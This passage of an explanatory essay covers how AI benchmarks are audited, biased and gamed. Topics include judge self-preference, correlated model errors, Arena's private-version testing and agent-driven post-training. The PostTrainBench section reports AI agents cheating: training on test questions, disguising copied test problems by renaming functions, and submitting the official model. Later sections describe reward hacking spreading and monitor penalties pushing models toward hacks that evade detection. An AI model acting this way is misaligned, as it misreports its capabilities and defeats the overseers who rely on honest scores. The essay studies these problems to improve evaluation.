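The ten wrong decisions add almost ten points and also distort comparisons. Suppose a rival model also passes 70 of the original tasks, fails the ten flawed ones, and passes four of the ten valid tasks that the developer removed. It now scores 66 / 80 = 82.5%. The two models would have tied at 77.8% after a correct audit, but they end up five points apart because the developer deleted only tasks that one model had failed.

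A model can also pass a task whose answer key is wrong, by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. This reverse error is harder to notice, because an auditor who reads only the failures never sees it. If it happened on five of the 70 passes, removing those tasks along with the ten flawed failures would give 65 / 85 = 76.5%. Having the same model audit its passes might not help, because it agrees with the key.

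Auditing only the failures can never lower a score. If a model passes P of N tasks and the auditor removes k failures, the score rises from P / N to P / (N − k). Repairing the tasks has the same bias, because a failure can turn into a pass but nobody re-examines the passes. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified started from the failures of its own o3 model, although OpenAI then stopped using the benchmark.

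### Whether models favour their own answers

An auditor often has to decide whether an answer is right, so it matters whether models judge their own answers fairly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then compare their own summaries with others without being told who wrote them. Each model tended to prefer its own. There were no human quality ratings for these comparisons, so a model could have preferred its own summaries because they were better. But when two models compared their summaries with each other's, their rates of choosing their own added up to more than 100%, which wouldn't happen if both chose the better one.

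GPT-4 could identify its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well they recognised their own writing, and the models' preference for it rose and fell with that ability. The order of the summaries also affected the models' choices. Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when two summaries swapped places, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders.

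A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on tasks with checkable answers, using cases in which exactly one of two answers was correct. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, when Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose that answer 86% of the time. An audit of disputed answer keys will contain many cases in which the model's own answer is wrong.

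*Beyond the Surface* (2025) extends the idea to open-ended answers by comparing a judge's scores for its own responses with separate "gold" judgments of their quality.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) dispute how much of the measured effect is self-preference. A judge that couldn't solve a question may have little idea which answer is right, and will sometimes choose its own by chance. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the substitute as often as its own, self-preference didn't explain its errors.

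They reran four earlier studies this way, including the two by Panickssery and Chen, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and none remained for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on news summaries. Some larger models kept more. On MMLU questions that Llama 3.3 70B had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer a 65% chance of being better, about 23 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes.

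A judge that guesses on hard questions can pass wrong answers from every model, which inflates all the scores. One that favours its own answers also changes how the models rank.

Newer models can strongly favor their own work even on yes-or-no questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models read programs and say whether each would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to miss the failure in its own program as in one by an unrelated model. One explanation is that a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared programs that were about equally hard to judge, and the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups.

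The effect varied widely. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. On a simpler test of following instructions, only two of the 12 judges showed a clear bias towards themselves. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, GPT-5 gave itself about four points out of 100 more than a panel of five other models did, after adjusting for how strictly GPT-5 scores in general. Part of that gap could be the panel's error, since its scores aren't known to be correct.

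### What hiding the author achieves

A model's name can influence a judge even when the content doesn't. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then had the same models score the choices. The models wrote no new text, so the judges had no writing style to recognise.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own choices higher scores on average. But some models had made better choices, which most judges scored highly, and two judges gave almost every choice a similar score. After Chae and colleagues excluded those two judges and adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, the overall self-preference disappeared.

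They then labeled selections as either the judge's own or another language model's, and half of the labels were false. The label "your own selection" raised the score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale compared with the other label, regardless of the selection's actual source. All ten judges showed this pattern.

Removing names from an audit takes almost no effort, and this experiment is a good reason to do it. Removing them may not be enough for code or prose, because a model may still recognise its own style, as GPT-4 did with its summaries.

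### Models that write the test

A model can also gain an advantage by writing the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write passages in four languages, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated every passage into English, and the model that had written a passage scored the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first.

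Xu and colleagues also had an unrelated program score the translations, to see how much of this came from writing the passages. The table shows how many places higher each model ranked on its own test than on the other models' tests. With three models, the largest possible difference is two.

| Model | Places gained by writing the test | Places gained by writing and scoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
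| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Each model was told to vary its topics and styles, but its passages still resembled one another more than they resembled other models' passages. In two of the languages, 22% of Gemini's passages repeated the same phrases many times. A model translated its own repetitive text better than other models did, which gave it an advantage even with an outside scorer. Selecting a more varied set of passages reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

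All three models score nearly perfectly in common languages, so the researchers chose languages that models handle poorly. The bias could be much smaller on an English or coding benchmark, though Xu and colleagues also found it in open-ended chat questions. *Silencer* (2025), another study of model-written benchmarks, reports that this kind of self-bias has several causes and that such benchmarks also tend to underrate certain models.

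### Why another company's model is only partly independent

Using another company's model as the auditor avoids direct self-preference, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers.

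After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more than models from different companies. In a larger set of 349 models, a shared company added about seven points, and a shared architecture added another eight. Choosing an evaluator from a different company therefore removes only a small part of the problem. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

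These shared errors affect grading directly. If a judge has no answer key and gets a question wrong itself, it will pass every model that gives the same wrong answer and fail any model that gives the right one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, because two good models will often agree just by being right:

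Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of questions and make the same mistake on about 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually give the same answer on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

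Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge free-text answers from a range of models without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions. The bias wasn't limited to models from one family. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models improved.

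A second auditor helps less if it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose each auditor misses 30% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, 9% of flaws will get past both. If the second auditor misses 70% of the flaws that the first one missed, 21% will get past both. These numbers are invented, but maintainers can measure the actual overlap by giving both auditors tasks with known flaws.

Having more models vote doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote often went against it. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

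When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong or the models may share a misconception. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On six of them, all four models gave answers that didn't match the key, and the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with the Claude models were often confident. The paper lists flawed questions as one possible cause, alongside shared biases and misconceptions. The sample is very small, and the overlap in wrong answers wasn't statistically significant. Someone has to work out the answers to the disputed questions, because another vote among models wouldn't show whether the key is wrong.

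### An independent judge that couldn't do the mathematics

A separate evaluator is of little use if it can't follow the work it is judging. Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 problems from mathematics competitions. Its makers trained a small model, Omni-Judge, to compare answers with the answer key. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a corrected version, Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician reviewed every problem, edited 647, and tagged 247 as unsuitable for automatic marking, for example because they required a proof or relied on a missing picture.

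On the remaining 4,181 clean problems, Ballon and colleagues had both Omni-Judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini mark answers from five leading models. The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that 14 involved a fault in the problem or its answer key. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal.

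The 96.4% applies only to answers on which the two judges disagreed. They disagreed on 8% of GPT-5's answers, so the errors found this way would affect roughly 7% of that model's answers. The audit couldn't detect errors that both judges made. Still, a few percentage points can decide a ranking when leading models have similar scores. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini was the judge. On the hardest quarter of the problems, the choice of judge changed one model's score by 12 points.

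A good evaluator doesn't always have to be separate from the models under test. GPT-5 mini was a much better judge than Omni-Judge, even though it came from the same company as GPT-5 and Omni-Judge came from none of the five companies whose models it marked. GPT-5 mini's marking put a Google model first.

Models that solve problems well also tend to judge answers well, so it can be hard to find an evaluator that is both competent and separate from the model under test. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the correlation between the two abilities ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, depending on the subject. On a very hard benchmark, the only models able to judge the answers may be the ones being tested. A maintainer can reduce this problem by giving the auditor help that the model under test doesn't have, such as a full reference solution, computer algebra software or an expert's notes.

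A model that grades answers well can still miss flaws in a benchmark if its instructions tell it to treat the answer key as correct. GPT-5 correctly answered that 28 of the problems with missing pictures couldn't be solved from the text alone, but GPT-5 mini compared each response with the key and marked all 28 responses wrong. A model that audits a benchmark needs instructions that allow it to conclude that the problem itself is flawed.

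### Flags that anyone can check

Separation matters less when a reported flaw is easy to check. One Omni-MATH problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The answer key listed only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 gave a more general answer that also covered (9, 2). For that pair, m² + n² is 85 and mn − 1 is 17, and 85 / 17 = 5, so the key was incomplete. Anyone can verify this arithmetic, so it is just as convincing if the model under test supplies it.

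Anyone can check a working exploit of a grader by running it and seeing whether false work passes. The proof checker Lean can similarly check a mathematical proof. If a model claims that a test rejects correct programs, it can supply such a program, but someone still has to agree that the program does what the instruction asked. Many of the disputed tasks in SWE-bench Pro depend on whether a competent programmer could have guessed an unstated requirement. That is a matter of opinion, so it matters a great deal who decides.

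Checking the flags also can't reveal what an auditor left out. In the example with 100 tasks, the developer could prove that all ten failures it flagged were on flawed tasks without mentioning the five passes on tasks with wrong answer keys. Every published flag would be correct, but the score would still be 77.8% instead of 76.5%.

The reverse error happens in practice. One Omni-MATH problem asked for the smallest positive whole number that didn't appear in any problem at a particular 2023 competition. Nobody could work this out without seeing the competition papers, but GPT-5's answer matched the key, and the judge passed it. Ballon and colleagues take this as a sign that the data may have leaked. They found the fault because the mathematician read every problem, including those that models passed.

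### Conflicts of interest in real audits

OpenAI had a stake in its audit of SWE-bench Pro because it reports its own models' scores on the benchmark. It also supplied both the agents and the researcher for one of the two reviews. The engineers in the other review judged each task before seeing the automatic analysis, which kept their judgments partly separate from it. But they saw only flagged tasks, and OpenAI reports that "not broken" wasn't the most common label for any of them.

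It's unclear which result OpenAI would have preferred. High scores help sell a model, but the company also uses such results in safety decisions, where a broken benchmark could make a dangerous model look less capable than it is. Withdrawing its own recommendation of the benchmark was also mildly embarrassing. The best reason to believe the overall finding is that independent auditors also found many broken tasks.

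Epoch AI runs FrontierMath and decides on corrections, but it states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI supports the project. Readers need to know whether a sponsor can see the problems and answers, and whether it can influence which problems are changed. The second question became more important in 2026, when corrections raised some OpenAI models' scores by more than 20 points.

Epoch AI reported that the corrections left the ranking largely unchanged. This is reassuring, because corrections that favoured the sponsor would tend to move its models up. But someone outside the project would have to see the private problems to confirm the corrections.

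An outside reviewer can also have a conflict of interest. In February 2026, OpenAI and Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, released EVMbench, which tests whether agents can find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts. Smart contracts are blockchain programs that often control money. The benchmark contains 120 flaws from 40 earlier security audits. Less than two weeks later, OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, published a review of part of the dataset and said at least four of the flaws EVMbench rated as high severity weren't real.

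One of the four supposedly let a user cancel the same order twice and receive two refunds. According to OpenZeppelin, the first cancellation erases the owner's address, and the program refuses to cancel an order without one. Another relied on a subtraction wrapping around to a huge number, but that contract's version of the programming language stops the transaction instead. If OpenZeppelin is right, a model would gain credit for reporting these nonexistent flaws and lose it for dismissing them. Auditing only a model's failures would miss the cases in which it agreed with the key.

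OpenZeppelin also questioned whether models had seen the answers. EVMbench blocks web access during a run, but most of its data comes from public audits in 2024 and 2025, and the training data for some of the best models ran to May or August 2025. The reviewers therefore focused on audits from after August 2025. They don't say how many flaws they examined, so we can't calculate an error rate for that group from the four they dispute. If the reviewers are right about those four, the error rate across all 120 flaws is at least 3.3%.

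OpenZeppelin sells security audits and was preparing its own AI security products, so it could benefit from casting doubt on a rival's benchmark. In one of the four cases, its argument also depends on its own software library working correctly. These interests are a reason to check the findings, which another security firm could do fairly easily by trying the described attacks on the contracts.

### A practical arrangement

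The maintainer should publish the rules for accepting a flag before anyone calculates a corrected score. That makes it harder to change the rules once someone knows which decisions would help a favoured model.

The auditors should examine every task if the budget allows. If not, they need a sample of passes as well as failures. In the example with 100 tasks, they might check all 30 failures and a random 30 of the 70 passes. If they find ten flawed tasks among the failures and three among the sampled passes, about seven of all the passes are probably flawed, and the estimated score is:

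(70 − 7) / (100 − 10 − 7) = 63 / 83 = 75.9%

With a sample of only 30, the true number of flawed passes could plausibly be anywhere from about four to 14, which would put the score between 77% and 74%. That whole range is below the 77.8% from checking only the failures.

When several models take the benchmark, the maintainer should choose the tasks without favouring any one model's failures. The simplest way is to sample tasks at random.

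The auditors shouldn't see the model's name, the result of an attempt or the current ranking. Mixing passes and failures in random order also helps, as does having the auditors work out their own answer before they see the answer key. If they need trajectories, the maintainer can remove names and final scores first, though the writing style may still identify the model.

At least two of the auditing models should come from different families. The maintainer can test possible auditors on tasks with planted faults and on sound tasks, then choose a pair that performs well and misses different faults. One of them can be a strong model from the developer's own family, because excluding it might mean missing real flaws. Pombal and colleagues found that using accurate judges reduced self-preference in a panel more than using judges from different families, though both helped. A person or a program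 should check every flag the models raise, since a majority vote may discard a correct flag that only one model raised.

Someone with no stake in the scores should approve the final list of changes. That person needs to see the rejected flags as well as the accepted ones, and should be free to publish disagreements without the developer's permission. For a private benchmark, the reviewer also needs confidential access to the problems. Developers shouldn't decide which flags count, but they can submit flags from their own models. They have often studied those models' failures more closely than anyone else.

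## What happens when the score becomes a goal

Independent audits and careful repairs don't keep a benchmark sound forever. Experts vetted SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but by February 2026 OpenAI had stopped using it, partly because models had learned some of its solutions. A benchmark becomes less reliable with repeated use because developers choose between versions of a model by their scores and train models on tasks like the ones it contains. Both practices can raise scores faster than they improve the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

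Developers constantly use benchmark numbers to choose the training data, the settings and the version they release, as Lambert explains in an online course on training language models.

### Reporting the best of several versions

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, and each can truly solve 70% of a certain kind of task. The developer tests all ten on a benchmark of 500 such tasks. Chance gives each score a standard error of:

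√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 2.05 percentage points

The developer then publishes only the highest score. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the middle:

1.54 × 2.05 ≈ 3.2 points

The published score will therefore be about 73.2%, although no version is better than 70%. The excess grows with the number of versions, but more and more slowly.

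| Versions tested | Expected excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points |
| 27 | 4.1 points |
| 50 | 4.6 points |

These figures assume that the versions' errors are independent, as they would be if each version were tested on its own random set of 500 tasks. In practice, all ten are tested on the same 500. If that set happens to contain many problems that suit this family of models, all ten scores rise together, and picking the highest doesn't increase this shared error. If the errors have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it from 3.2 points to 1.6.

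Running the winner again on the same 500 tasks won't reveal the shared error, and a developer who uses those tasks to make dozens of decisions will gradually collect changes that suit those particular tasks. Fresh tasks would expose both kinds of error. In the example, the winner's score on a new set would fall back to 70% on average.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that began in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator, now called Arena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses:

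P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests. It found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions under anonymous names and publishing only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025 it counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. It found none from academic laboratories. Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta.

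The researchers submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena twice to measure how much a second try could raise a score. They didn't tell Arena the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above the average.

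Arena disputed much of this. It pointed out that the two identical models' scores had overlapping margins of error, and that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that this gain would fade as new votes came in. It also said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as Arena's system could handle.

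Both sides can be right about the identical models. The 17-point gap was ordinary noise, and a company allowed to choose between the two scores would have published the higher one, 1069.

The estimates of 11 and 50 points seem to measure different things. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of roughly six points, so the best of 50 equal versions would score about 14 points too high by luck, which is close to Arena's figure. For the best of 20 to gain 50 points, the versions' scores would have to vary by about 27 points, far more than luck would produce with that many votes. Unless each version had received very few votes, most of a 50-point gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters like each version.

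New votes remove the luck but not those differences. Arena sees this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. It is a benefit if voters' tastes match what users need, but Meta's Llama 4 entry shows how the two can differ. Willison (2025) quotes the operator's statement that Meta had entered a version customised to suit human preferences and should have made this clearer. The operator then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard.

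Companies can also train on the prompts and votes they receive from the contests their models take part in. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (those whose internal values anyone can download) together received about 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data did little to improve the model's performance on other tasks.

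Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as the judge, so the result doesn't prove anything about the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues put the correlation between ArenaHard and the leaderboard at 98.6%. But a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena conversations, so the size of the gain on the leaderboard remains unknown. Both sides also had a stake in the argument, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena was defending its own product.

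### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena's published rules include neither measure. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows a company to test several versions and withdraw one before its score is final.

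Other rules have become stricter. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), issued before the operator renamed itself Arena, the score of a model tested before release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a company that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the version on Arena is the one it will release. The 2025 policy also gave higher-scoring models more contests, and so more data, but under the current policy public models typically have an equal chance of appearing.

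Fresh votes help address lucky scores, as the written promise does for substitutions like Meta's, but readers still can't see how many versions a company tried before it found the one on the leaderboard.

### Agents that train a model towards a benchmark

Training can raise a score much further than selecting among finished models can, because it changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour in the rewarded attempts more likely. Suppose 10 of every 100 attempts at hard coding tasks pass honestly, and another 5 pass because the model tampered with the tests. All 15 earn the same reward, so a third of the attempts that training reinforces involve cheating.

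*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) studied what happens when an AI agent does the training. Each agent had ten hours on a single H100, a powerful graphics processor, to improve a small "base" model's score on one benchmark. A base model has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The agent could search the web, collect data and use any training method, but it wasn't allowed to train on the test questions, alter the scoring or submit a different model. Another model checked for violations, and a run that broke the rules received the base model's score.

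Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official versions of the same models, which companies had trained to follow instructions, averaged 51.1%. The ICML conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent.

Much of the improvement was in how models presented their answers. Base models often know an answer but write it in the wrong format. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt and dropping the usual chat format, without any training, raised the average by 10.6 points to 18.1%, compared with the 15.7 points that Opus 4.6 gained. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to format answers and follow instructions.

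When the target is narrow, AI agents sometimes train a model to score higher than its developer's own version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B specifically for BFCL, a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly, and the model scored 89%. Google's version, which it had trained for many uses, scored 67%.

Some gains came from cheating. In the later runs, the checking model flagged 23 violations by five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions from GPQA, a science test, and repeated them ten times in its training data. Opus 4.6 put test problems into its training examples and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 stopped training after repeated failures and submitted the official model instead.

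Other cases are less clear. Opus 4.6 also looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those weaknesses. Rank and colleagues count this as contamination, but human developers also study failures and write training data to fix them. The difference is whether the failures come from practice questions or from the test itself.

Opus 4.6 had the highest average score and the most flags, with 12 across 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their results support this only weakly, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags. The checking model could also have missed cheating or flagged runs that had none.

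PostTrainBench has since become a target itself. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that other researchers built to raise scores on it, and describes a way to generate similar tasks for training agents. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% with one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, compared with 44.8% for the official version. Its version scored higher than the official one on BFCL (93.5% to 84.0%) but much lower on the writing benchmark (13.6% to 49.2%). An overall average hides this unevenness. Later agents may also improve partly because they have practised on this kind of task.

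### How learned cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on one benchmark may also cheat elsewhere. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) built a setting in which they could check both whether an answer passed the tests and whether its mathematics was right. They could identify a hack without a model to judge it, because any answer that passed with wrong mathematics was one.

The researchers first trained models on example solutions written by another model, a common way to prepare for reinforcement learning. The models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the examples contained cheating. The cheating came back during reinforcement learning, which made it more common and spread it to other kinds of task. A developer can therefore accidentally teach a model to cheat by failing to remove a few bad examples. The 1% figure applies to the open-weight models and the setting in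 this study, and the threshold could be higher or lower elsewhere.

A greater worry is that a model rewarded for cheating may start to misbehave in ways unrelated to tests, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that learning hacks in training can lead to this broader misbehavior.

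One proposed remedy is to teach the model that cheating in training is acceptable, so that it doesn't come to see itself as generally dishonest. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this with about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers then trained models on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a model could pass by cheating. They trained other models on a version with the loopholes closed, to separate the effect of cheating from that of training in general. The documents didn't prevent the misalignment.

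Measuring how far such habits spread requires tasks unlike the ones used in training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses 1,073 tasks, only 100 of which involve code, and has Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether each answer is a hack. The judge sees the answer but not the tested model's reasoning, so it can miss shortcuts that only the reasoning would reveal.

### Rewarding an auditor's approval

An obvious way to keep a faulty grader from teaching a model to cheat is to add an auditor and reward the model only when its work passes the tests and the auditor finds nothing wrong. The model can earn this reward by working honestly or by cheating in ways the auditor doesn't notice.

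Suppose 90 of every 100 hacks a model produces are obvious, and the auditor catches 90% of those. The other ten are subtle, and the auditor catches only 20% of them. At first, it catches 83% of all hacks. It misses nine obvious hacks and eight subtle ones, so nearly half of the cheating that training rewards is now subtle. If the model's later hacks follow that mix, the auditor will catch only 57% of them. After another round, it will catch 29%.

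The model may well cheat less often overall, which is a gain. But the drop in the auditor's flags overstates the improvement, because the remaining hacks are the ones the auditor is worst at detecting.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* cites earlier work in which penalties from a monitor, a program or model that watches for cheating, sometimes led to honest behaviour and sometimes to evasion. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with the same low monitor reading, even though some contained little cheating and others were almost all cheating.

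An auditor can therefore still be useful in training, but a separate evaluator has to measure the result. The same applies if a developer keeps the auditor out of the reward and only uses its verdicts to choose which version to keep, because that choice favours versions whose faults the auditor misses.

### Publishing flaws helps both repair and gaming

Published findings help benchmark maintainers. Wang and colleagues, for example, used reports of past cheating to build BenchJack. One of those reports concerned IQuest-Coder-V1. Its developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had obtained about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the version history.

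A developer can learn where a grader is weak from the same information, and so can a model trained on it. A working exploit is especially easy to copy. A maintainer has to repair every affected task and persuade people to stop using the old version, while someone who wants a higher score needs only one unfixed flaw.

Keeping flaws secret would leave readers trusting bad scores, so a reasonable compromise is to publish in two steps. The auditor can immediately report the kind of flaw, the number of tasks affected and the effect on scores, and give the exploit only to the maintainer. Readers have to trust the auditor's report until the flaw is repaired, when the auditor can publish the exploit for others to check.

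### What the defences cost

No single defence stops both selection and training, and all of them cost something.

| Defence | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Outsiders can't check the tasks for errors | Developers can still select by score, and prompts may leak during testing |
| Rotation | Someone has to write and check new tasks, and old scores stop being comparable | Models can learn the style of the tasks |
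| Limited submissions | Developers get less feedback | Developers can select with a similar test of their own |
| A held-out auditor | Its findings can't guide training or selection | It may share blind spots with the first auditor |
| Several unlike measures | More work, and someone must decide how to weigh them | Developers can optimise the combined score |

Most popular benchmarks lack even the first of these. CodeSOTA's *Every lab quotes the same benchmarks. How many can you train on?* counted 47 benchmarks that leading AI companies cite and classified 33 as fully open. The count is the website's own, but it is consistent with the older benchmarks, whose answers were online from the start.

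A maintainer can keep tasks private only by controlling where the model runs. If it runs on its developer's servers, the developer can in principle record the questions. Singh and colleagues note that companies running their own models for Arena could collect every prompt those models received. A contract or a separate copy of the model reduces this risk, but a contract depends on trust, and few companies want to hand over a copy. Keeping tasks secret also hides mistakes, as it did with FrontierMath.

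Regularly replacing a benchmark's tasks limits how long a leak remains useful, but each new set needs a fresh audit. Mercor (2026) revised APEX-Agents, its test of professional work, after models gamed the grading by covering many possible answers. The new judge gives no credit for this, and experts audited the tasks three times before settling on 80 in each field. Running a few models on both the old and new sets helps readers compare scores between them.

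Limits on submissions reduce selection directly. In the earlier table, testing three versions instead of 27 cuts the expected excess from 4.1 points to 1.7. A limit of three versions at a time is weaker, because a company can test three more the following week. Publishing every score, as Singh and colleagues proposed, would let readers judge the excess.

Using more than one auditor or measure reduces the benefit of exploiting a single weakness. Snorkel AI (2026) averages the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on its coding benchmark, so an answer that exploits a weakness in one judge gets only part of the benefit. Adding a different kind of measure helps more than adding a second judge of the same answers. Arena now has a leaderboard for agents that uses both votes and evidence such as whether people download the files an agent produces.

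New measures can have faults too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that its "steerability" score used to reward an agent for fixing a mistake after a user complained. A model had more chances to earn credit if it made more mistakes, and earned none if it got things right the first time. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026 to count every turn it could judge.

### When a higher score is real progress

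Developers can fairly reply that improving a model on a good benchmark is how the field makes progress. If a test covers the skills a pilot needs, training pilots to pass it produces better pilots. Gemma-3-4B's 89% on BFCL may likewise mean that the agent taught it to call functions well, in which case people who need a model for that would have good reason to choose it.

A held-out test can show whether a higher benchmark score reflects a real improvement. Before the developer starts work, someone else sets aside new tasks that require the same ability but come from a different source. Suppose the model then rises from 60% to 75% on the benchmark. If it also rises from 60% to 73% on the held-out tasks, nearly all the improvement is real. If it reaches only 62%, most of the gain is specific to the benchmark, and with 500 held-out tasks the two-point rise could be chance.

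The two sets also need to be about equally hard. To check this, the maintainer can run several older models that nobody has tuned for either set. If those models score about the same on both, a large gap between the new model's two scores probably comes from its training rather than the choice of tasks.

Sometimes changing the existing tasks is enough to expose a shortcut. In an example from AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, a model has to find the rule that explains which plants are toxic. The intended rule is that plants with purple leaves are toxic, but a model can also pass a simple check by listing each plant by name with the right label. When the researchers rename the plants, the intended rule still works and the list fails. This test is easy to run, but it catches only shortcuts that depend on the names.

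The choice of held-out tasks depends on the claim. New function-calling tasks would show whether Gemma really learned that skill, but checking whether it had become worse at conversation or mathematics would need separate tests. In the Arena data experiment by Singh and colleagues, the model improved greatly on prompts like those it had trained on and very little elsewhere. That is progress for someone who cares only about such prompts, but it isn't evidence that the model is better in general.

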